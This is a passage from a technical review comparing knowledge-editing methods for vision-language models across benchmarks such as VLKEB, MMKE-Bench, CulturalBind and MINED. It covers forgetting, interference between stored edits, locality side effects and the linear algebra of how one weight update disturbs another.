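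Zhu and colleagues compared MEND and GRACE with LoRA and BalancEdit, two editors that Chen and colleagues did not test. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a low-rank update for each of them, here in every feed-forward block of the language model. BalancEdit resembles GRACE but stores a retrained copy of part of a layer, which the model uses when an input is close enough to a stored key. Zhu and colleagues varied the length of the edit sequence on one medical model, the 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-Vision (Huatuo 7B). The table gives their results as percentages. Generality here means the share of related questions, previously answered wrongly, that the model now gets right.

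| Editor | Reliability, 1 edit | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits | Text generality, 1 and 200 | Image generality, 1 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 21 | 19 | 13 | 38, 19 | 46, 47 |
| GRACE | 73 | 67 | 62 | 54 | 24, 21 | 68, 52 |
| BalancEdit | 100 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 52, 48 | 73, 39 |
| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 68 | 57 | 73, 62 | 95, 69 |

Whether LoRA or BalancEdit scores higher depends on the number of edits. LoRA leads by ten points after 50 edits, is level with BalancEdit after 100 and trails by ten points after 200. BalancEdit retains more of the edited answers, while more of LoRA's corrections carry over to other patients' images.

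Of the six models tested, LoRA does worst on Huatuo 7B. After 200 edits, its reliability is 96% on LLaVA-Med, 98% on BioMed-Qwen, 94% on the 34-billion-parameter Huatuo and 97% on Janus-Pro, a general model. On Qwen3.5-2B, another general model, it is 65%. BalancEdit ranges from 60% to 89% across the six models and beats LoRA only on Huatuo 7B and Qwen3.5-2B. On the medical models, though, LoRA also makes wrong nearly all of the previously correct answers to certain other questions.

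BalancEdit's losses depend heavily on α, a setting that controls how close an input must be to a stored key. When a new edit falls within that distance of an old one, BalancEdit retrains the old edit's copy instead of making another. With α at 0.01, 200 edits to Huatuo 7B produced 131 copies and 93% reliability. At 0.05, the value in the main tests, they produced 11 copies and about 68% reliability. At 0.5, all the edits shared one copy, and reliability was 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues also compared the weight changes needed for edits that shared a copy, and about half of the pairs were in opposing directions. A small α improves reliability but keeps edits from applying to many related questions. On LLaVA-Med, image generality was 37% at 0.01 and 72% at 0.2.

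Some of the generality scores may overstate how well edits generalize. On Huatuo 7B, MEND corrects 18% of the questions it edits but appears to correct 46% of the matching questions on other images. Many of the benchmark's answers are "yes" or "no", so a model that changes its answers will get some of them right by chance. The same effect may explain why LoRA on LLaVA-Med seems to get better at carrying a correction to a different type of scan, from 22% after one edit to 55% after 200. By then the model also gets wrong 46% of the comparable questions it used to answer correctly, which looks more like answers changing in both directions than corrections carrying over.

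*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier medical test with 6,987 invented corrections, measured edits at gaps of 10, 20, 50 and 100. SERAC stayed stable as the gap grew, while fine-tuning lost reliability and did increasing damage to unrelated answers. In the single-edit tests, however, SERAC's reliability was only 35.97 on BioMed-Qwen, 63.49 on LLaVA-Med and 57.05 on HuatuoGPT-Vision, whereas fine-tuning the last layer of the language model scored between 94 and 100. Fine-tuning would therefore have to lose much of its reliability on these medical models before SERAC overtook it.

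Editor rankings agree only partly across benchmarks. SERAC's stability in MedMKEB matches Chen and colleagues' E-VQA results on LLaVA-1.5, where it leads FT-L by 88.08 to 79.67 after 100 edits, but on VLKEB FT-L leads by 75.41 to 72.25. Editors with an outside memory have no general advantage in M3Bench either, since LoRA beats both GRACE and BalancEdit on four of the six models. GRACE's 73% after a single edit is also far above the 3.6% it got in Yang and colleagues' text-only test when the model had to generate its own tokens. Shorter answers probably explain the difference.

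MEND has the most consistent ranking in long sequences, usually last. It ranks last on all six models in M3Bench after 200 edits, and in six of Chen and colleagues' nine combinations after 100. But it fails for different reasons. Chen and colleagues' version makes single edits well and then loses them as the sequence continues, while on Huatuo 7B even single edits seldom work.

For single edits to HuatuoGPT-Vision, Xu and colleagues report a reliability of 99.97 for MEND, while Zhu and colleagues report 18% in M3Bench. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Xu and colleagues used EasyEdit, while Zhu and colleagues wrote their own evaluation to avoid teacher forcing. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since LoRA and BalancEdit both reach 100% under the stricter scoring. The two teams also used different questions and trained MEND separately, and Zhu and colleagues gave it only one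 pass through the training edits.

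## Are old edits forgotten, or do new ones fail to take hold?

A model that gets only 30% of its edits right after a long sequence may have learned most of them and then lost them as later ones arrived. It may never have learned them. Or it may still hold every edit, in an outside memory or a shared copy of some weights, but apply the wrong one or a blend of several. Protecting old edits helps against forgetting but doesn't help an editor that can no longer make new ones.

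*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes sequential editing as a balance between plasticity, how readily a model takes in new knowledge, and stability, how well it keeps what it has. Forgetting old edits is a failure of stability, while failing to learn new ones is a lack of plasticity. Interference between stored edits fits neither term well, because it can affect the newest edit as much as the oldest.

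An edit's age helps identify why it failed. Forgetting affects the oldest edits most, while growing resistance to editing affects the newest most. If stored edits disturb one another, age should matter little.

### Concepts that the models could not recognise

The CulturalBind benchmark allows this comparison on fairly recent models. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), with 3,216 images of 1,090 cultural concepts from 14 regions, including dishes, festivals, animals and musical instruments. Each concept is a category, so a model that learns to recognise the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, has to recognise other nadaswarams too, whereas an edit in VLKEB only has to carry over to another picture of the same person or place.

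Models can often describe these concepts when given their names but fail to name them from images. Qwen3-VL 4B could describe 56.2% of them but scored only 34.6% on naming. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 73.8% and 38.2%. Nikandrou and colleagues took their edits from these naming failures, so every edit replaces a model's wrong answer with the correct one. This gave 871 edits for Qwen3-VL 4B, 864 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 796 for Gemma 3 12B.

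Single edits nearly always worked. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL 4B as percentages. As before, FT-L fine-tunes the last language layer and FT-M fine-tunes the projector. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the last language layer to prefer the right answer to the model's earlier wrong answer. WISE has two versions, which use unrelated text questions (WISE-T) or unrelated image questions (WISE-V) to learn when to apply the edited weights.

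| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text portability | Image portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 100.0 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| FT-M | 98.5 | 79.7 | 25.1 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| DPO | 99.8 | 78.9 | 62.8 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 88.1 | 85.9 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| WISE-T | 100.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
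| WISE-V | 83.8 | 85.5 | 79.6 | 12.7 | 10.5 |

The portability columns show that the model learns little else from an edit. The text-only questions name a concept and ask what it looks like. FT-M changes only the projector, which these questions don't use, so its 15.7% must be the unedited model's score. No other editor beats that by more than 0.1 points, and on the two larger models none beats the unedited score.

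The image questions show the concept without naming it and ask for a fact about it, such as the region where people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. The models score low on these questions too. Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a sample of 2,724 answers to both kinds of portability question before and after editing. Across the three models, 236 answers went from wrong to right and 198 from right to wrong.

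They suggest that a model may recognise the object only in its later layers, after the layers that recall facts. Most of the editors change the second half of the language model, which would be too late. FT-M acts before the language model, yet its image portability is only 2 to 5 points above FT-L's, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perfect recognition would also leave the scores far below 100. Over the whole benchmark, Qwen3-VL 4B scores 34.5% on factual questions when given both the image and the name, and 23.9% when it has to identify the concept from the image.

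### Old and new edits in the same model

Nikandrou and colleagues then made up to 250 sequential edits, in five random orders, with every method except IKE and MEND. By 50 edits, every method's average score had dropped sharply. From 50 to 200 edits, the methods scored close together and none was consistently best. At 250, FT-L and DPO fell to nearly zero on both Qwen3-VL models. That average includes locality, so these models had also stopped giving their original answers to unrelated questions, which is a general breakdown rather than forgetting alone. The methods kept the settings that had worked best for single edits, and gentler settings might have held up for more edits.

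To look for forgetting, Nikandrou and colleagues compared the earliest and latest quarters of the edits in the same edited Qwen3-VL 4B. Each cell gives the earliest quarter's score, then the latest quarter's.

| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 19.2, 54.4 | 16.0, 39.2 | 10.4, 35.2 |
| FT-M | 8.8, 53.6 | 6.7, 43.2 | 2.7, 5.6 |
| DPO | 16.8, 56.8 | 16.8, 44.0 | 15.3, 34.7 |
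| WISE-T | 29.6, 24.8 | 28.0, 26.0 | 20.8, 25.6 |
| WISE-V | 29.6, 31.2 | 32.0, 28.7 | 26.4, 28.0 |

The paper does not say how many edits the final model had received. It almost certainly had not received 250, because FT-L's average was close to zero by then, whereas here more than half of its latest edits still work. The reliability scores suggest 100 edits, because every score is a multiple of 0.8 points. A quarter of the sequence would then be 25 edits, and testing these in each of five orders would give 125 tests, each worth 0.8 points. The earliest quarter's edits would each have 75 to 99 others after them, and the latest quarter's at most 24.

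Forgetting is the only plausible explanation for FT-L's 35-point difference. The edits were in random order, so the early ones were no harder than the late ones. The early edits were also made while the model was still close to its original state, in which FT-L succeeds every time, so they must have worked at first and failed later. The comparison doesn't explain why the latest quarter reaches only 54.4%. Some of those edits may never have taken hold, or the model may have lost them within a couple of dozen edits.

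WISE-T does not show this age pattern. Its newest edits do slightly worse than its oldest, so the number of later edits does not explain which ones fail. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that WISE's decline does not come from forgetting and is consistent with interference among accumulated edits. Their evidence rules out gradual forgetting like that seen in FT-L. But WISE-T succeeds on every edit when that edit is the only one made, so most of its early edits presumably worked at first and then stopped working.

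Two other explanations could account for the same flat scores. The model might forget old edits while also becoming harder to edit, with the two effects cancelling out. Or it might lose each edit almost at once, so that even the latest quarter consists mostly of lost edits. This second explanation is plausible because each WISE edit changes a random 20% of the copied weights, so ten more edits would leave only about 11% of the weights changed by an earlier edit untouched (0.8 to the tenth power). Testing each edit as soon as WISE made it would separate these explanations, but the published results do not include such a test.

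### Why GRACE looks stable

GRACE's average hardly changes as the sequence grows, even though its reliability declines, because most of that average never depended on the edits. A reworded question or a new photograph rarely comes close enough to a stored key for GRACE to apply the edit. After one edit to Qwen3-VL 4B, GRACE scores 99.5% on the edited question, 2.4% on rewordings and 4.6% on other images, with text and image locality of 93.0% and 97.4%.

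Those five scores average 59.4. If GRACE lost every edit but kept its locality, the average would still be 38.1. FT-L starts at 80.6 and can fall almost to zero, so its decline looks much steeper on the same graph. Part of WISE-T's apparent stability also comes from locality, since its text locality stays above 85% throughout the sequence.

GRACE usually stays inactive when a question is reworded, so its near-zero generality score of 2.4% is roughly what the unedited model would get. CulturalBind's results for the other editors therefore seem to contain little of the partial credit that inflates scores elsewhere.

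### How quickly edits disappear

Testing an edit immediately and again after later edits shows when the loss happens. Huang and colleagues did this on VLKEB in 2024, with five models that are now old. They tested at gaps of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 later edits, and the table gives the scores at 0, 10 and 100.

| Model | FT-L, reliability | FT-M, reliability | SERAC, reliability | SERAC, text generality |
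|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100.0, 57.5, 47.2 | 99.5, 28.0, 30.8 | 90.4, 90.3, 90.5 | 89.2, 41.3, 35.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100.0, 74.5, 62.8 | 99.8, 45.5, 40.1 | 96.2, 96.1, 95.5 | 95.3, 58.4, 54.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.9, 88.6, 72.3 | 100.0, 95.6, 69.6 | 98.6, 98.6, 98.6 | 97.5, 74.6, 70.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 96.3, 61.5, 49.1 | 100.0, 39.0, 33.2 | 96.5, 92.8, 92.7 | 93.8, 43.1, 40.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 99.6, 44.6, 47.0 | 100.0, 40.4, 35.1 | 98.9, 92.0, 87.7 | 97.8, 73.6, 62.8 |

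With fine-tuning, the edits clearly took hold and then faded. On every model except LLaVA-1.5, most of the loss came within the first ten later edits. FT-M on BLIP-2 lost over 70 points over those ten edits and nothing more over the next 90. Its final score, near 30, could mean that every edit was gone, because an unedited model already predicts some of the right tokens, but Huang and colleagues do not give the unedited model's reliability.

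SERAC fails differently. Its scores on the original questions hardly change on the first three models, but its scores on reworded questions drop by 23 to 51 points across the five models after only ten more edits. SERAC still stores the edits word for word, but Huang and colleagues explain that a reworded question no longer matches any stored question exactly, so SERAC sometimes retrieves the wrong edit. This is the clearest example of stored edits interfering with one another, and a test that used only the original wording would miss most of it.

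SERAC's reliability was less stable in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where it scored 72.25 on VLKEB with LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits, 26 points lower than Huang and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model to answer from the stored edits, while Huang and colleagues used the same language model as the backbone. It is unclear whether this difference explains the gap.

In *MINED*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They applied FT-L to LLaVA-1.5 and measured how well the model retained edits on six kinds of question.

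| Question asks for | Gap 0 | Gap 10 | Gap 20 | Gap 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current fact | 100.00 | 83.36 | 76.36 | 70.02 |
| The fact during a stated period | 100.00 | 72.75 | 69.25 | 68.25 |
| The fact on a stated date | 100.00 | 62.36 | 58.47 | 52.22 |
| The fact at the time of another event | 100.00 | 67.76 | 59.56 | 53.52 |
| Which of two facts came first | 100.00 | 60.04 | 54.60 | 43.11 |
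| The fact after a stated interval | 100.00 | 67.39 | 62.60 | 53.88 |

The average falls from 100 to 69 after 10 later edits and to 57 after 50, so here too most of the loss comes early. Jiang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning fits each new edit too closely and disturbs the weights that earlier edits rely on.

### Edits that never took hold

The result for MEND is more extreme. After 50 edits on BLIP-2, about 20 on LLaVA-1.5 and about 14 on MiniGPT-4, the edited models began to output "NaN", the marker for an invalid number, so Huang and colleagues had to leave MEND out of their graphs. They attribute this to the growing distance between the edited weights and the original ones on which MEND was trained.

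Newer editors can have the same weakness. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LDKE, an editor whose weight changes come from a MEND-style network. LDKE's reliability, generality and portability fell to nearly zero after only ten edits, and the paper gives the same explanation. Unedited models usually get some portability questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the edits damaged the model as well as failing to take hold.

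Failed learning is harder to notice when the model keeps working. In *MMKE-Bench*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested edits consisting of an image and a written description, sometimes several sentences long. They made an edit, added others and then tested the first again. SERAC's scores barely changed on most measures, and they concluded that its explicit memory preserves edited knowledge.

Their other results suggest instead that SERAC had learned almost nothing on text questions, so it had little to forget. For LLaVA-1.5, SERAC scores 37.09 on text-only questions about edited people, objects and places, whether three, six or ten edits follow. FT-M scores 37.14 on the same questions, which must again be the unedited model's score. SERAC is also within about 0.2 points of the unedited score on the benchmark's other two kinds of knowledge.

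SERAC's edits may sometimes have worked briefly on questions with images. Its score on gestures, signs and similar visual knowledge fell from 41.09 to 29.71 after three more edits, then stayed nearly level.

### Does the kind of knowledge matter?

MMKE-Bench is the best benchmark for finding such differences because it tests the same editing methods on three kinds of knowledge. Visual entity edits change facts about people, animals, buildings and other identifiable things. Visual semantic edits change the meaning of something seen, such as a referee's gesture or a traffic sign. User-specific edits add facts about a person's pets, possessions or favourite singers.

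These scores start from different levels, and answers earn credit for individual tokens, so raw scores are a poor guide to what the model retains. For text-only questions, FT-M's score can again serve as the unedited baseline for calculating how much of FT-L's improvement remains after ten later edits.

| Backbone and knowledge | Unedited | Just after the edit | Ten edits later | Improvement kept |
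|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, entities | 37.14 | 52.80 | 50.44 | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5, visual semantics | 27.83 | 49.00 | 41.51 | 65% |
| BLIP-2, entities | 20.09 | 37.30 | 31.24 | 65% |
| BLIP-2, visual semantics | 18.34 | 34.67 | 24.74 | 39% |

Both backbones lose visual semantic knowledge faster than entity knowledge. After 80 later edits, LLaVA-1.5 keeps about 28% of its improvement on visual semantics.

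Results on questions with images only partly support this. With FT-M, visual semantic scores fall more than entity scores, by 14.7 points versus 7.0 on LLaVA-1.5 and by 24.4 versus 14.5 on BLIP-2. With FT-L, both scores fall by nearly the same amount, about 4 points on LLaVA-1.5 and about 8 on BLIP-2.

User-specific knowledge is harder to compare because Du and colleagues measured the gap between an edit and its test in users, each with up to nine items, instead of in single edits. On text questions, LLaVA-1.5 keeps about 63% of FT-L's improvement after one more user's edits and 51% after five more users' edits. That is less than it keeps for entities after ten edits, but five users may bring up to 45 edits, so these results don't establish that personal facts are forgotten more easily.

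MINED suggests that reliability also depends on whether later edits require different answers. Jiang and colleagues also made all 1,504 edits to LLaVA-1.5 before testing any. Under FT-L, reliability fell from 97.99 in single editing to 31.03 on questions about current facts, and from 96.16 to 9.33 on questions dated by another event. But on questions with impossible dates, such as which club a player will join in 2075, reliability stayed at 100 for dates too far in the past and 98.97 for dates too far in the future.

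The correct answer to all of those impossible-date questions is "Unknown", so each new edit reinforces the earlier ones. An edit about one footballer's club, by contrast, pushes the model towards a name that is wrong for the next footballer. FT-M's score on facts at a stated date also fell from 94.88 to 2.17, while its scores on the two kinds of impossible date changed by less than 6 points.

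## What happens to abilities that no edit was meant to touch?

Correcting the name of one footballer should not affect how well a model counts cars or reads a street sign. Researchers check for such side effects with locality tests and with general benchmarks, which measure whether the edited model's answers are right. Editing papers nearly always report locality, but few report general benchmark results for the edited model.

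### Answers about unrelated images

Chen and colleagues measured locality against the original model. The table gives their scores for LLaVA-1.5 after edits from E-VQA. Song and colleagues reprint the scores at 100 edits.

| Editor | Text locality, 1 edit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Image locality, 1 edit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 99.61 | 95.56 | 83.47 | 55.55 | 94.78 | 81.50 | 54.44 | 48.99 |
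| FT-M | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.95 | 55.98 | 43.39 | 41.47 |
| MEND | 91.02 | 2.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 90.22 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| LEMoE | 99.28 | 85.19 | 78.57 | 71.45 | 96.98 | 49.81 | 53.28 | 46.23 |
| SERAC | 82.05 | 64.91 | 62.13 | 62.46 | 23.78 | 15.50 | 12.90 | 15.69 |
| RECIPE | 94.27 | 90.34 | 87.37 | 86.95 | 88.88 | 88.11 | 85.08 | 87.03 |

After 1,000 edits, FT-M has changed more than half of the model's answers about unrelated images and none of its answers to text questions. In LLaVA-1.5, FT-M adjusts only the projector, so all the damage must be there. Each edit is meant to change what the language model receives for one image, but it changes weights that the projector uses to convert every image.

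Unlike FT-M, FT-L doesn't change the vision encoder or projector, so the language model receives the same image vectors as before. The damage is in the last language layer, which also processes text questions, and both locality scores fall to around 50. A low image-locality score therefore doesn't show that the model's visual processing has become worse. FT-L and FT-M end within eight points of each other on image locality, although FT-L changes how the model answers and FT-M changes what it receives from the image.

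Over 1,000 edits, FT-M loses more image locality than FT-L on all three datasets: 55 points against 46 on E-VQA, 35 against 16 on VLKEB, and 65 against 20 on E-IC, where FT-M falls from 100.00 to 35.14. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with their editor, M-ORE, which limits changes in directions that earlier edits have used. After 100 E-VQA edits to LLaVA-1.5, image locality was 91.90 when M-ORE edited the projector and the language model. It was 79.80 when M-ORE edited only the vision encoder and the projector, and reliability was lower too.

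### Wrong routing and damaged weights

SERAC has an image locality of only 23.78 after a single edit. The routing must be at fault, because one edit can't cause accumulated damage and SERAC never changes the original model's weights. In these tests, SERAC's classifier is BERT, which reads only text, so an unrelated picture with a similarly worded question can be matched to the edit. SERAC's smaller model then answers, usually differently from the original model.

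Routing errors can still grow with the number of stored edits, since each edit adds another chance of a false match. In Li and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2 and E-VQA, SERAC's image locality was 80.00 with one stored edit, 40.06 with ten and 37.60 with 100. The first figure is based on very few answers, but the decline is large. Like SERAC, LEMoE leaves the original weights unchanged, yet it loses 47 points of image locality on LLaVA-1.5 within ten edits.

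Routing errors can be undone. Emptying SERAC's store would restore every original answer at once, whereas undoing 1,000 FT-L edits would require a saved copy of the old weights.

An experiment by Song and colleagues separates the two causes within one editor. Their method, ROSE, writes edits into a copy of one weight matrix and uses a gate to control which inputs the copy can affect. After 1,000 VLKEB edits to LLaVA-1.5, image locality was 88.39 with the gate and 25.97 without it, while text locality fell from 100.00 to 76.87. The gate operates only when the model answers, so the edited weights should be the same in both runs. If every input passed through those weights, most answers about unrelated images would change.

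Keeping edits outside the weights doesn't always cause side effects, though. RECIPE's image locality stays between 85 and 89 throughout the E-VQA sequence, and on captions it is still 94.84 after 1,000 edits. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, however, IKE, which puts its corrections in the prompt, had an image locality of only 15.00 after one E-VQA edit and 11.24 after 100.

### How firm are the locality figures?

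The same editor can look harmless in one paper and destructive in another. Li and colleagues state that they followed Chen and colleagues' protocol, and both teams fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on caption edits from E-IC.

| Editor and team | Reliability, 1 edit | Image locality, 1 edit | Reliability, 100 edits | Image locality, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L, Chen and colleagues | 73.48 | 99.06 | 65.08 | 89.19 |
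| FT-L, Li and colleagues | 100.00 | 28.01 | 86.00 | 11.33 |
| FT-M, Chen and colleagues | 56.19 | 100.00 | 59.41 | 72.93 |
| FT-M, Li and colleagues | 100.00 | 26.11 | 84.57 | 8.32 |

Li and colleagues' caption edits succeeded far more often than Chen and colleagues' and changed far more unrelated answers. On E-VQA, the two teams' results for FT-M are close, with reliability of 82.90 and 85.67 after 100 edits and image locality of 43.39 and 46.19. Harder training on each edit therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. Something specific to captions must differ, but the papers don't make clear what. Chen and colleagues' FT-M preserved every unrelated answer after one caption edit, but it may barely have made the edit.

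After 100 E-VQA edits to LLaVA-1.5, MEND's image locality is 0.62 in Chen and colleagues' tests but 61.67 in Li and colleagues'. In Li and colleagues' tests, MEND's locality also often rises as the edits continue. For caption edits to LLaVA-1.5, image locality rises from 8.33 after ten edits to 31.33 after 100, and seven of the eight text and image locality scores across both backbones and datasets rise over the same interval. A damaged model is unlikely to return to its original answers. The rise would make sense if the scorer compared each model with the one just before it, as in Li and colleagues' formula, because a broken model that stays broken would count as unchanged.

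Averages also hide how much individual edits vary. A later paper by the same team, *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined successful M-ORE edits on LLaVA-1.5. It counted an edit as leaking if text or image locality fell below 95% just after the edit. It found that 7.20% of the edits leaked, and another 2.00% both leaked and failed to carry over to reworded questions or new images. So about one successful edit in eleven had a noticeable side effect, even though M-ORE is designed to avoid side effects.

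### Can the edited model still see, count and read?

Locality doesn't show whether a changed answer is better or worse, so Li and colleagues also ran MME, a general benchmark for vision-language models, on edited versions of LLaVA-1.5. MME has 14 categories:

- Four concern basic visual facts, namely whether a named object is present (existence), how many there are (count), where they are (position) and what colour they are.
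- Five concern recognition of celebrities, landmarks, scenes, artworks and posters.
- One, OCR, tests whether the model can read text in an image.
- Four require reasoning about the image, through common sense, arithmetic, translation of visible text or understanding of computer code.

MEND's accuracy on MME's existence and count tasks fell to nearly zero after 100 edits. MME questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right. The near-zero scores therefore point to the same general breakdown as the invalid outputs MEND produced in Huang and colleagues' tests, rather than a specific loss of the ability to count.

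FT-M declined steadily in several categories. Its poor image locality shows that its answers changed, and this decline shows that many of the changed answers had been right before. M-ORE stayed close to the unedited model, and its advantage over the other editors was clearest on OCR and arithmetic. Li and colleagues publish all these results as curves, for six categories in the main paper and eight in the appendix, with no table of scores. Their text singles out only existence, count, OCR and arithmetic, so the results support a ranking of the editors better than an estimate of how much ability the model loses with each one.

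AlphaEdit also stayed close to the unedited model, but it made fewer successful edits. After 100 edits on LLaVA-1.5, its reliability was 71.33 on E-VQA and 51.98 on E-IC, compared with 97.43 and 94.64 for M-ORE.

AlphaEdit's results also show that locality can fall while general ability is largely preserved. After 100 caption edits, its image locality was 56.90, meaning that a large share of the unrelated answers had changed, but its MME curves remained near those of the unedited model. The two tests use different questions, and the locality questions come from OK-VQA, where several answers are often reasonable. A model might switch between two of these answers without losing any ability.

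### Changes inside the model

Side effects can also appear in the model's hidden states (the vectors passed from layer to layer) before they affect its answers. In the plots by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, the vectors for unrelated inputs still largely overlapped with the originals after 500 M-ORE edits to LLaVA-1.5. They were about as stable with AlphaEdit, but with MEND they had shifted after only a few edits to BLIP-2.

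The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks, because a plot of this kind shows only the overall distribution of the vectors. If the vectors for a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat swapped places, the clouds of points from before and after editing would still overlap perfectly. Measuring how far each input's vector had moved would rule this out. The plot is better at revealing a collapse like MEND's, in which the whole distribution shifts, than at confirming that nothing has changed.

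### Does editing reduce hallucination?

Das and Jena (2026) claim in *DSCA* that their editor preserves general abilities and lowers hallucination by 3 to 5%. The editor confines the corrections for each concept to a separate part of the model's internal space. They tested it on five benchmarks and on CHAIR, which checks whether captions mention objects that are not in the picture. They compared it with methods including LiveEdit, DualEdit (an editor with separate branches for images and text) and MRT, which tunes a model's internal representations.

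| Method | MME | MM-Vet | VQA-v2 | TextVQA | COCO captions | CHAIR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveEdit | 73.4 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 61.5 | 120.6 | 21.1 |
| DualEdit | 74.1 | 55.6 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 121.4 | 20.8 |
| MRT | 70.9 | 50.8 | 80.2 | 59.3 | 118.2 | not given |
| DSCA | 76.3 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 64.7 | 123.8 | 15.9 |

The "3 to 5%" is a difference in percentage points between DSCA and other methods. DSCA's CHAIR score is 5.2 points below LiveEdit's and 4.9 below DualEdit's. The lower end of the range comes from a method built to suppress hallucinations, which scores 18.5, or 2.6 points more than DSCA. These comparisons don't include the unedited model. If it scored 22, all the methods reduced hallucination, but if it scored 14, they all increased it and DSCA increased it least. Das and Jena don't report the unedited model's score on any of the six tests, or how many edits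 were made before them, so the results support only the claim that DSCA leads to less hallucination than other editors.

The same gap affects the claim that DSCA preserves general abilities, but the table does contain some evidence of side effects. DSCA and LiveEdit both leave the original model frozen and add corrections only for inputs that seem relevant, so with the same backbone they would score identically if neither acted on the benchmark questions. Their scores differ on every benchmark, by 2.8 points on VQA-v2 and 2.9 on MME. If they did use the same backbone, at least one of them was changing answers to general questions.

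Some of those changes may be improvements. The edits in E-VQA and E-IC come from VQAv2 and COCO Caption, which are also two of the benchmarks in the table. An editor trained on such examples could get better at similar questions, so a higher score could reflect that training as well as preserved ability.

### Abilities that remain untested

Results from text-only models suggest that tests should cover more abilities and longer runs of edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every 100 edits on tasks such as recognising sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. With two established editors, AnyEdit and RECT, the model's scores on three tasks had fallen to nearly zero by the first check. With a third, MOSE, scores fell more slowly and reached nearly zero by 500 edits, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed most of the decline.

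In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied up to 1,000 edits. Three of the five combinations of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although every edit succeeded and locality looked normal. Those runs used the editors' published settings.

Even a stable benchmark score can miss a loss. Anand gave models a passage that contradicted something they remembered and measured

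log [P(remembered answer) / P(passage's answer)].

The higher the value, the more the model relies on its memory rather than the passage. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a cautiously tuned version of LoRA had reduced the spread of these values by 36% across facts that no edit had touched. The model had become less selective about when to rely on a document, yet its MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places. An image or a document can also conflict with a vision-language model's memory, but the multimodal editing studies discussed above don't test which one the model relies on.

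Their benchmarks mostly call for short answers about one image, or for captions that are usually only a sentence long. None of these studies tests conversations over several turns, comparisons between several images, or explanations of a paragraph or more. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) suggests that this is a serious omission. It ranked the abilities that models lost after learning new knowledge through ordinary fine-tuning. Instruction following declined most, followed by question answering over several turns and then resistance to hallucination. Reading text in images and mathematical reasoning declined less. If sequential editing has similar effects, MME would mostly measure the abilities that decline least.

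These tests also leave out refusals and other safety behaviour. *EVA* (2026), which edits models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), describes research on editing for safety in vision-language models as scarce. It deals with intended changes to safety behaviour, not with whether hundreds of factual corrections weaken refusals by accident. The nearest evidence again comes from fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training on a narrow task can weaken a model's safety training. FT-L and FT-M repeat narrow fine-tuning for every edit, so they could plausibly have the same effect. The effect is less likely with an editor that leaves the original weights alone and rarely acts on unrelated inputs, though a routing error could still replace a refusal with an answer from a stored edit.

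## Why do edits interfere with one another, and what do images add?

An edit to a weight matrix applies to every input, so the same change can both undo earlier edits and damage unrelated answers. How much a correction for one input affects another depends on how similar their representations are at the edited layer, and images can make those representations more or less similar.

### How one correction reaches another

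A feed-forward layer multiplies a key k by a matrix W to produce its output. ROME's update is easiest to follow without C, its summary of the keys that ordinary text produces. Suppose an editor has already corrected the output for k₁ and now needs the layer to return v₂ for k₂. The output for k₂ has to change by e = v₂ − W k₂, so the new matrix is

W′ = W + e k₂ᵀ / |k₂|².

Multiplying this matrix by each key gives

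W′k₂ = W k₂ + e = v₂

W′k₁ = W k₁ + e (k₁·k₂) / |k₂|².

The new edit works exactly, but it also adds (k₁·k₂)/|k₂|² times the same correction to the old one. This added term is zero only if the dot product k₁·k₂ is zero. Song and colleagues state the same condition for a whole sequence of edits, requiring that each new update give zero when multiplied by the inputs of all earlier edits. Interference from fine-tuning depends on the dot product too, because the gradient for a single token is also a column vector times k₂ᵀ.

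The invented keys below show how images can change that share. Entries of 1 represent the wording of a question, and entries of 3 represent stronger visual features.

| Two edits with | First key | Second key | Share of the second correction that reaches the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, no images | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| Different questions, a shared visual feature | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | 90% |
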